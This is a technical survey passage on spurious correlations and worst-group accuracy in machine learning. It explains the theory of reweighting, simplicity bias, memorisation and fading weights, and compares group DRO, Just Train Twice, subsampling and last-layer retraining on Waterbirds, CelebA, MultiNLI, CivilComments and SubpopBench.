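*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) sets out the identity behind reweighting. If each example's weight is its probability in the target population divided by its probability in the training population, the expected weighted loss over the training population equals the expected ordinary loss over the target population. For a target population with four equal groups, each minority example here gets 19 times the weight of a majority example.

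In general, giving minority examples w times the weight of majority examples changes the threshold shift to ½ log (19 / w). This produces the following accuracies on data like the training data:

| Weight of a minority example | Threshold shift | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 1.47 | 99.3% | 31.8% | 96.0% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 95.2% | 63.0% | 93.6% |
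| 19 (equal groups) | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

A weight of 5 raises minority accuracy by 31 points and lowers average accuracy by 2.4. Raising the weight from 5 to 19 adds another 21 points for the minority groups but lowers average accuracy by a further 9.5. With a weight above 19, the threshold would shift the other way and the majority groups would have the lowest accuracy. A developer who cares about both minority and average accuracy might reasonably choose a weight between 5 and 19.

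The average accuracy lost by ignoring a depends on how noisy the core feature is. If x has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the shift under ordinary training falls to 0.37 and minority accuracy rises to 89.7% without reweighting. Ignoring a then gives 97.7% accuracy in every group, compared with an average of 99.2% for the best rule. Clearer images can therefore reduce both the reliance on a spurious feature and the accuracy lost by removing it, and the shift approaches zero as the noise does.

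### A preference for simple features

Networks trained on CelebA use gender to predict hair colour, even though the hair is visible in the photograph and gender adds no further information about its colour. The two-feature model does not explain this. It implies that the best possible rule ignores spurious features whenever the core feature is sufficient, but it does not predict which rule training will find.

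Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) investigated which features this process favours in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A feature that separates the labels at a single cut-off is therefore simpler than one in which positive and negative cases alternate in several bands.

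In one experiment, researchers joined two pictures into a single image. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, the bottom half was a photograph of a car or a truck, and both halves always corresponded to the same label. At test time, they scrambled one half so that it no longer carried information about the label. Scrambling the digits lowered the accuracy of four standard networks to chance, while scrambling the vehicles made no difference. The networks had not used the photographs at all, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

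The preference for simple features persisted even when it reduced accuracy. Shah and colleagues built a dataset with one simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and many complex features that each predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy. When the simple feature was added, they used only that feature and stayed at about 95%. A wide search over training settings did not help. In their other experiments, averaging several networks did not help either, nor did adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs.

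They also proved the effect for a network with one hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output) on a stylised dataset. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined features more generally and established the bias for this type of network.

Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real spurious features tend to be simple. This is plausible for a bright tube compared with the faint edge of a lung, but their datasets were artificial. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, object that this explanation describes the early part of training and does not explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. It also does not explain why a network would prefer one of two equally simple features.

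Reweighting cannot help in the digit-and-vehicle experiment because the two halves agree in every training image, so there is no minority group to upweight. Balanced groups may not be enough either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can harm a group even in balanced data with no obvious spurious feature, if that group's cases are more complex for the model.

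### Memorised minority examples

A large network can often fit every training example, including the exceptions to a spurious correlation. It can fit the exceptions by memorising them, using accidental details of each example that don't help with new cases. Many parameter settings then fit the training data perfectly, and the network's performance on new cases depends on which one training produces.

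A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An example's margin is its label y times its score, so it is positive when the classifier is right. If some linear classifier fits all the examples, gradient descent on the usual classification loss gradually approaches the max-margin classifier, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

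This rule can favour a spurious feature over a perfect core feature. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples are minority examples. The core feature equals y exactly, while the spurious feature is larger and equals 10 × a. Each example also has a pattern of random detail that overlaps with no other example's. If each pattern has a squared length of 1,000, using it to add a margin of m to its example adds m² / 1,000 to the sum of squared weights.

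A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, which gives a squared norm of 1² = 1. If it uses the spurious feature instead, a weight of 0.1 gives every majority example a margin of 1 and contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared norm. The 50 minority examples then have a margin of −1, so the classifier must add 2 to each margin through that example's own pattern, which contributes another 50 × 2² / 1,000 = 0.2. The total is 0.21, about a fifth of the squared norm needed with the core feature alone.

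The minimum-norm solution takes about 0.17 of the score from the core feature, 0.74 from the spurious one, and the rest from the patterns. A new minority case has a pattern that was not in the training data, so its margin is about 0.17 − 0.74 = −0.57. The classifier is right on all 1,000 training examples and wrong on every new minority case, even though the core feature perfectly predicts the label.

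Puli and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds when the minority examples are few, the spurious feature is large in scale and the inputs contain enough random detail. In their simulation, a linear classifier learned from 1,000 examples in which the spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time. It reached 100% accuracy on the training data but stayed below 40% on new data in which the match rate was only 10%. The classifier had 300 features, so the failure does not require a model with more parameters than training examples.

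This can happen even when the spurious feature is not large in scale. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) observe that, on images of digits and everyday objects, a linear classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples. They suspect this is because larger datasets contain more hard examples. Fitting the few minority examples through the core features therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset that way. The classifier with the smallest weights uses the spurious feature for the majority and needs the core features mainly for the minority.

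They turn this into a bound on the spurious feature's weight. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority examples through the core features, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples. If the spurious feature is +1 or −1, its weight in the max-margin classifier is between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. With r = 1/16, the weight is at least 0.5. As the groups become equal in size, r rises towards 1 and the upper limit falls towards zero.

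Sagawa and colleagues studied the harder case in which the core feature is noisy, and explained the outcome by the number of examples a classifier has to memorise. To illustrate with 1,000 examples from the two-feature model, a classifier that relies on the spurious feature a gets the 50 minority examples wrong and must memorise them, while one that relies on the core feature x gets 15.9% of all examples wrong and must memorise about 159. Training favours a because it requires less memorisation. The count is only a rough guide, since some examples take more memorisation than others, but the paper's proof rests on the same comparison. The memorisation needed grows with the number of minority examples if the classifier uses the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole dataset if it uses the core feature.

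Their theorem compares two models trained with equal group weights. The worst-group error is at least two-thirds, worse than guessing, when the model has enough random features to memorise the training data, and below a quarter when it has none. The theorem assumes an extreme imbalance, with at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, but simulations with a ratio of nine to one showed the same pattern. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the data, while very large models levelled off at about 55%. Increasing model size did not raise the worst-group error when the groups were equal in size or when the researchers made the spurious feature uninformative.

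### Slow correction during training

Gradient descent can also leave a classifier relying on a spurious feature that the max-margin classifier would ignore. Nagarajan and colleagues demonstrate this with a dataset that has only four kinds of example. The core feature equals y exactly, the spurious feature a is +1 or −1, and there is no random detail to memorise. The max-margin classifier for this dataset puts no weight on a, however strongly a correlates with y.

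Training takes a very long time to get there. Suppose a matches y in 95% of examples, the loss is e^(−margin) and both weights start at zero. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights after training time t are

weight on a = ½ log [(1 + 1.9t) / (1 + 0.1t)]

weight on the core feature = ½ log [(1 + 1.9t) × (1 + 0.1t)]

At the start, the weight on a grows 0.9 times as fast as the weight on the core feature, because a is right in 95% of examples and wrong in 5%. It later levels off at ½ log 19, or 1.47, equal to the threshold shift in the two-feature model. The weight on the core feature keeps growing logarithmically, so the ratio of the two weights falls only from 0.24 at t = 1,000 to 0.11 at t = 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio shrinks in proportion to 1 / log t in a wider class of problems, and more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger.

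This classifier gets all four kinds of example right because the core feature always has the larger weight. Its remaining reliance on the spurious feature causes errors if the core feature is faint in a new example, or if the spurious feature is stronger than it was in training.

To check that the effect occurs in neural networks, the researchers built image datasets in which a spurious feature matched the label exactly half the time. They then copied the matching examples until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying adds no new examples, so it does not change the max-margin classifier. Networks trained on the data with copies nevertheless relied more on the spurious feature.

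Reweighting is effective against this kind of reliance. If each minority example in the four-point dataset has a weight of 19, the two groups' pushes on a cancel, and the classifier's weight on a stays at zero throughout training. Reweighting may not work when the reliance comes from memorisation, because the max-margin classifier itself may rely on the spurious feature.

### Why the weights fade

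In a model that fits every training example, the effect of reweighting can disappear as training continues. The reason is easiest to see with the exponential loss. If an example has margin m and weight w, its weighted loss is

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

Giving an example a weight of w has the same effect as subtracting log w from its margin. For a weight of 19, log w is 2.94. When majority examples have a margin of 3, a minority example with this weight needs a margin of about 6, twice as large, to reach the same loss. But once a model fits all the examples, it can reduce the loss further by scaling up its parameters, so the margins keep growing. When majority margins reach 300, the minority example needs about 303, a difference of only 1%. The decision boundary then depends almost entirely on where the training examples lie.

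This does not happen in the original two-feature model, where the labels overlap, so no rule based on x and a can fit every example. Scaling up the parameters would make the loss on the misclassified examples grow without bound, so the parameters stay finite. The weights therefore continue to determine which errors the classifier makes, however long it trains.

Fading is harmful only if the max-margin classifier is bad. In the four-point dataset, training with or without weights eventually leads to a classifier that ignores a. In the example with 50 memorised cases, both kinds of training lead to the classifier that is wrong about every new minority case.

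Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed that the effect of weighting fades during training in practical networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, most of the weights had an effect indistinguishable from that of no weighting. This remained true when they deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images, since the network could fit the wrong labels too.

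They found the same pattern when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, the results took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for only three or four epochs, so many would have stopped while the weights still had an effect. The experiments weighted whole classes and did not involve spurious features, so they show that the effect of the weights fades but not how this changes results for a minority group.

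Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained these observations formally. They assume that all importance weights lie between fixed positive limits and that the loss has an exponential tail, as the standard classification losses do. They also assume that the model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and that scaling all the parameters by a constant scales the output by a power of that constant. Some common networks without bias terms (constants added inside each unit) meet the scaling condition.

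For linear classifiers that can fit the training data, Xu and colleagues bound the distance from the max-margin direction after t steps. Up to a constant factor, it is at most

(log n + D + M) / (γ × log t)

where n is the number of examples, M limits the size of the weights and γ is the largest achievable margin. D measures how far the chosen weights are from an ideal set that emphasises the examples closest to the boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast training approaches the max-margin classifier but not where it ends up. When the data cannot be fitted perfectly, the weights do change the final solution. For nonlinear networks the result is weaker. It shows that, with very light regularisation, the smallest margin approaches the same maximum whatever the weights, which does not guarantee that differently weighted networks give the same answers.

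### Methods that keep changing the weights

Group DRO adjusts the weights during training by repeatedly raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that adjusting weights during training does not necessarily prevent fading. Its theorems cover any method that minimises a weighted average of the losses, provided that each weight eventually settles at a positive value.

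The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared loss, (score − y)² / 2. Each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the total change is also a weighted sum of those inputs, however the weights vary. If the n inputs are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), exactly one such change makes the model fit all n labels. Ordinary training and any weighting method that drives the training error to zero must therefore end at the same parameters if they start from the same point.

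Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also proved that linear models trained by any of these methods with the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, approach the max-margin classifier.

The squared-loss result extends to neural networks with extremely wide layers. Such networks behave almost like linear models during training, and the difference between the weighted and unweighted versions shrinks to zero as the width grows. The logistic case is harder because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation breaks down. The network theorem for this case requires some regularisation, and it guarantees agreement with the max-margin solution only on examples far enough from the boundary.

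These assumptions limit what the theorems imply for practice. Real networks have finite width and change their internal features during training, which the linear approximation leaves out. Developers also rarely train for as long as the theorems require. The results are a good reason to expect little from reweighting when a large model is trained to a perfect fit, but they do not show that it is useless in general.

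### Early stopping and regularisation

Stopping early preserves the effect of the weights because the margins have not had time to grow. When typical margins are around 3, a shift of log 19 is about as large as the margins. The drawback is that the effect of the weights then depends partly on when training stops, and the right stopping time can't be worked out from the weights.

Regularisation can achieve something similar. An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss, which discourages large parameters and keeps the margins finite. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not, which fits the theory, since dropout does not penalise large parameters. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of the effect,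 but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

The penalty has to be strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues proved, for very wide networks with a squared loss, that if a regularised model still reaches a training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of an ordinarily trained model by at most a constant multiple of √ε. The two models can therefore differ substantially only if the regularised one fits the training data noticeably worse. In effect, a strong penalty recreates the situation in the two-feature model, where the classifier must make some errors and the weights influence which ones.

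Byrd and Lipton considered this an awkward solution. A developer who wants minority examples to count 19 times as much has to tune a penalty that has no obvious connection to that number. The developer would need to try several settings and compare them on separate data with group labels. Xu and colleagues add that a strong penalty changes the margins, so the model may not perform better on new cases even though the example weights have more influence.

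### Subsampling

Subsampling drops majority examples until the groups are equal in size. Its effect does not fade, because it changes which examples the model has to fit. In the example with 50 minority cases, subsampling keeps only 50 of the 950 majority cases, so a matches the label in exactly half of the remaining examples. Reversing the sign of a throughout the dataset would then leave the problem unchanged, so the unique smallest-norm solution must assign zero weight to a and classify every new case by the core feature.

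Subsampling changes the memorisation count in the two-feature model in the same way. With 50 examples of each kind, a classifier that relies on feature a must still memorise 50, but one that relies on feature x must memorise only about 16. Sagawa and colleagues proposed subsampling based on this argument, and found that with it, larger models did better on the worst group in two image benchmarks. Byrd and Lipton had also observed that removing examples of one class clearly changed a network's predictions, and that reweighting the remaining examples to compensate did not undo the change.

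Repeating minority examples does not have this advantage. A copy lies in the same place as the original, so it adds no new constraint on the max-margin classifier. Over a long training run, the effect of copying fades, as the effect of weighting does.

Subsampling discards data. In the example above, the developer loses 900 of 1,000 cases, and with them most of the information about the core feature. Puli and colleagues warn that a model is more likely to overfit the smaller dataset. Subsampling is therefore most attractive when the smallest group is large enough to learn from.

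### Changing the loss or the data

The fading result depends on the loss having an exponential tail, so a different loss can avoid it. Zhai and colleagues discuss a loss whose tail falls as a power of the margin m, such as 1 / m². Multiplying this loss by a weight w is the same as dividing the margin by √w, and a proportional change matters as much at a margin of 300 as at 3. Earlier work had shown that, with such a loss, the weights permanently affect the solution for linear classifiers. Another option is to adjust the model's scores so that smaller groups must reach larger margins. According to Zhai and colleagues, multiplying the scores by group-specific factors changes the final solution, while adding constants affects only the course of training.

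Puli and colleagues propose a loss that discourages large margins. The loss falls until an example's margin reaches a chosen value and rises beyond it, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. A classifier that relies on a spurious feature tends to have large margins on majority examples and small ones on minority examples, so equalising the margins reduces that reliance. They prove that, in their linear setting with fewer features than examples, a classifier with equal margins on all training examples uses only the core feature.

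This method needs no group labels for training, and in their experiments it improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training on three benchmarks. The proof has two limits. When a model has more parameters than examples, many classifiers have equal margins, and some may still use the spurious feature. The proof also requires a core feature that completely determines the label. In the two-feature model, where x is noisy, the spurious feature helps predict the label in the training population, and a developer has to decide how much average accuracy to give up for better accuracy on the minority groups.

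Finally, Zhai and colleagues point out that the end point of training depends on the training examples and the starting parameters, even though it does not depend on the example weights. Pretraining on a large, varied dataset can provide a better starting point. New minority examples can help where copies of existing ones cannot, because each new example has its own random detail, and the model must either memorise that too or rely more on the core feature.

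## Benchmark experiments on reweighting, resampling and retraining

In theory, reweighting has little effect on a large network that fits every training example, unless training stops early or a strong penalty keeps the parameters small. Most tests of this prediction use the same four public datasets, which include a label for the spurious feature in every example. Researchers can therefore train a model without the group labels and still measure its accuracy in each group.

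### The four datasets

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or not blond | Sex | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation |
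| CivilComments | Toxic or not toxic | Mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments with no mention |

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water scenes from another collection. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background. The set contains 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land.

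CelebA consists of real photographs. Its only small group is blond men, with 1,387 training images compared with 22,880 of blond women. The images of people who are not blond are split almost evenly, with 71,629 of women and 66,874 of men.

In MultiNLI, the second sentence of each pair follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used negation to write contradictions. If the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", the pair is a contradiction 76% of the time, compared with 30% otherwise. But only 7% of pairs contain one of these words, so a classifier cannot reach high accuracy with this shortcut alone.

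The link in CivilComments is weaker still. About 16% of the comments that mention one of eight identities (such as female, Black or Muslim) are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. Some papers use four groups, based on the label and whether a comment mentions any identity. Others use 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of identity and label. Worst-group scores from the two versions are not comparable. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists which papers use which version.

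The experiments nearly always fine-tune a pretrained network, typically ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, on one of these datasets.

### Group DRO

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. If L_g(f) is classifier f's average loss on the training examples in group g, the algorithm looks for the f with the smallest value of

max over g of L_g(f)

This maximum equals the largest possible value of the weighted sum q₁L₁(f) + … + q_mL_m(f), where the weights q are non-negative and add up to 1, because the largest sum puts all the weight on the worst group. The algorithm by Sagawa and colleagues starts with equal weights and adjusts them as it trains:

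1. Draw a training example and calculate its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network by a gradient step on this example, scaled by the weight of its group.

Suppose there are four groups, η is 0.1, and the loss is 2 in one group and 0.1 in the others. Ten updates for each group at these losses raise the worst group's weight from 25% to 69%. As the network improves on that group, its weight grows more slowly and the other groups' weights can catch up. An earlier algorithm switched to the group with the highest loss at each step, which sometimes made training unstable.

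Group DRO needs a group label for every example in the training set and the validation set (held-out data for choosing settings such as the stopping time), but not for new cases.

The 2019 experiments established both the problem and the importance of regularisation. Ordinary training to convergence reached average test accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI. Worst-group test accuracies were much lower:

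| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

At convergence, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. The networks were at least 99% accurate on every group's training examples and made their errors mainly on new ones, so group DRO had little training loss left to reduce.

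With a strong penalty or early stopping, the network misclassifies some training examples. Under ordinary training, these errors fall in the small groups, where they raise the average loss least. With early stopping, ordinary training reached only 7.1% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds training images, compared with 74.2% for group DRO. Early-stopped group DRO had average test accuracies of 93.2%, 91.8% and 81.4% on the three datasets, between one and four points below those of converged ordinary training.

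Small groups also tend to have a larger difference between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant chosen on the validation set. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

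Group DRO also outperformed fixed weights that give every group the same total influence. With both methods tuned, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, while fixed weights reached 88.0% and 83.3%. On MultiNLI, group DRO reached 77.7%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 64.8% for fixed weights, apparently because equal influence gave the rarest group too much weight. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always gives the group DRO solution, but finding it is as hard as running group DRO. For neural networks, such weights may not exist.

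### Just Train Twice

Group labels for a whole training set are expensive. In CivilComments, someone has to read each comment and note every identity it mentions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a way to find many of the minority examples without group labels:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs and list the training examples it gets wrong.
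2. Train a second model on all the data, repeating each listed example a chosen number of times.

The method assumes that the first model learns the spurious feature early and therefore errs mostly on examples where that feature points to the wrong label. On Waterbirds, the list of its errors contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of the list but only 1.2% of the training data. The list was much less useful on MultiNLI, where only 2.2% of it came from the worst group.

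Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI, and from 57.4% to 69.3% on the 16-group version of CivilComments. These gains closed an average of 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Average accuracy fell most on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

Liu and colleagues then altered the Waterbirds list to find out which of its properties mattered. Replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group barely changed the result (86.0%), so the mix of groups mattered more than the particular images. Removing the waterbirds on water from the list lowered the result to 80.7%, even though these images fit the usual pattern. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set, and the list seems to help partly by correcting this class imbalance.

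Keeping the list fixed also matters. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when Liu and colleagues updated the list every ten epochs and 88.6% when they updated it every 50. CVaR DRO, a related method that focuses at each step on the examples with the highest current loss, reached only 75.9%.

Just Train Twice does need group labels for the validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the method scored 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, which removed its advantage. However, the validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, the method scored 86.9% with 119 labelled images and 76.0% with about 60.

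### Subsampling and simple balancing

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested whether these methods improve on balancing the data. They either subsampled the larger groups or kept all the data and sampled each group equally often. They also tried both approaches with classes instead of groups, which requires only class labels. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, with five runs of each. They selected models by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

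| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Resampling by class | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Subsampling by class | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Resampling by group | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
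| Subsampling by group | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Subsampling by group did about as well as group DRO on three of the four datasets while discarding most of the data. It reduced Waterbirds from 4,795 images to 224 and CelebA from 162,770 to 5,548. An epoch took an average of 5 minutes across the datasets instead of 39. Subsampling also depended least on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only models with a weak penalty and no early stopping, its average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points, compared with 12 for resampling by group and 10.3 for group DRO. This agrees with the theory that the effect of subsampling does not fade.

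MultiNLI was the exception, with group DRO 8.4 points ahead of the next-best method. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that complete balancing is too drastic when so few pairs contain a negation. It discards over 95% of the data, or has much the same effect through early stopping, to remove a shortcut that affects only a small part of the dataset. Group DRO can adjust its weights more gradually.

With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA after tuning the penalty and the stopping time. Idrissi and colleagues used the same type of pretrained network with a wider search and obtained 85.5% and 79.7%. Some of the improvement that papers credit to a new method may therefore come from better tuning. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, Just Train Twice averaged 74.1% over the four datasets, hardly more than ordinary training (73.5%) and less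 than resampling by class (76.2%).

Tuning for worst-group accuracy relies on group labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

### When balancing the classes backfires

Resampling by class uses no group labels in training, but it did well only with careful tuning. LaBonte and colleagues tested three forms of class balancing in networks they trained without early stopping: resampling (upsampling), reweighting (upweighting) and subsampling.

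On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training with both upsampling and upweighting, and ended no better than without any balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfit the smallest group in the rare class. CelebA has 5.7 times as many images of non-blond people as of blond people, so upsampling shows the network each blond man 5.7 times as often as each non-blond person. Over a long run, the network can memorise the 1,387 blond men. Stopping training at the right moment seems to prevent the collapse.

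Subsampling by class does not repeat examples, but whether it helps depends on which class contains the minority groups. In CelebA, the minority group is blond men, who are in the rarer class, so subsampling keeps all of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, one minority group, landbirds on water, is in the more common class. Cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 leaves about 56 of the 184 on water, and worst-group accuracy falls.

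LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches in a mixture method, which drops part of the common class, for example until the ratio is 3 to 1, and then resamples the remaining examples so that both classes appear equally often in training. It was the best class-balancing method on Waterbirds, at 81.1%, but on CelebA plain subsampling was better, at 74.1%. On the four-group version of CivilComments it reached 77.6%, higher than any method in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, including those that trained with group labels. Selecting the settings by worst-class accuracy led to the same choices as selecting by worst-group accuracy, so these results did not require group labels.

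Class balancing also affects whether larger models help. The 2020 study by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that larger models could do worse on minority groups. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters and found that worst-group accuracy generally rose with size if the classes were suitably balanced. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable balancing method, accuracy stayed level or fell as size increased.

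### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds and then replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey:

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, normal test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
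|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

With the backgrounds removed, all three networks recognised the birds about equally well, including the one trained without any birds on the wrong background. The main fault was therefore in how the networks combined their features. The last layer, a linear classifier, can give too much weight to background features.

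The remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), follows directly from this:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Take held-out data with group labels and subsample them until the groups are equal in size.
4. Fit a new last layer to these examples by logistic regression with a penalty.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) reached worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, close to group DRO's results, without group labels for the training set. However, it fits the model's last layer on group-labelled held-out data, which Just Train Twice uses only for tuning. Retraining that layer takes minutes even for a large network.

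The networks in this experiment had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and may have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images that joined a digit to a second picture, as in the simplicity-bias experiments by Shah and colleagues. When the digit always matched the label, the networks again relied on the digit alone. A new last layer could still classify the second picture accurately if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, the new layer was accurate for vehicles too. DFR can therefore work only if the network has learned to represent the core feature, and a network may not do so when that feature is complex and the shortcut holds for every training image.

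Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, investigated why changing one layer helps so much. The main reason was that groups were better balanced in the held-out data than in the training data. This balance helped even without group labels, which suggests that the composition of the held-out set can matter more than its group labels.

### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Most of these experiments covered a handful of datasets that all contain a known shortcut. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) created a broader benchmark, SubpopBench, with 20 algorithms and 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. They trained over 10,000 models. For each algorithm on each dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and ran the best combination with three random seeds.

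The datasets fall into four groups according to the main difference between their training and test data. In some, a spurious feature predicts the label in training but not in testing. In others, one class is rare (class imbalance), an attribute such as a demographic trait is rare regardless of the label (attribute imbalance), or some attributes are missing from the training data (attribute generalisation).

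The main comparison used no group labels, so methods designed for groups had to treat each class as a group. The methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy where the main problem was a spurious feature or class imbalance. They helped little under attribute imbalance, and results often got worse when attributes were missing from training. On CheXpert, one of the two main chest X-ray collections, worst-group accuracy was 41.7% with ordinary training and 75.8% with DFR. On MIMIC-CXR, the other, ordinary training reached 68.6%, and none of the 16 alternatives beat it by more than 0.1 points.

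Averaged over all 12 datasets, ordinary training scored 59.9%, Just Train Twice 60.1%, group DRO 64.5% and DFR 66.2%. The three best methods trained most of the network first and then retrained the last layer on balanced data. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of balancing the data at each stage separately. Balancing it for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious features and 11.9 for class imbalance, but did not help with attribute imbalance. Balancing it for the other layers helped only with attribute imbalance, by 1.1 points. This suggests that ordinary training usually learns good features, but not always.

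Across models, higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower worst-case precision (also called positive predictive value). To see how this can happen, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a classifier detects 50 of them while falsely flagging 27 healthy patients. If the groups are the sick and the healthy, its worst-group accuracy is 50%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 65%. A lower cut-off might detect 80 sick patients but falsely flag 180 healthy ones, which would raise worst-group accuracy to 80% but reduce precision to 31%.

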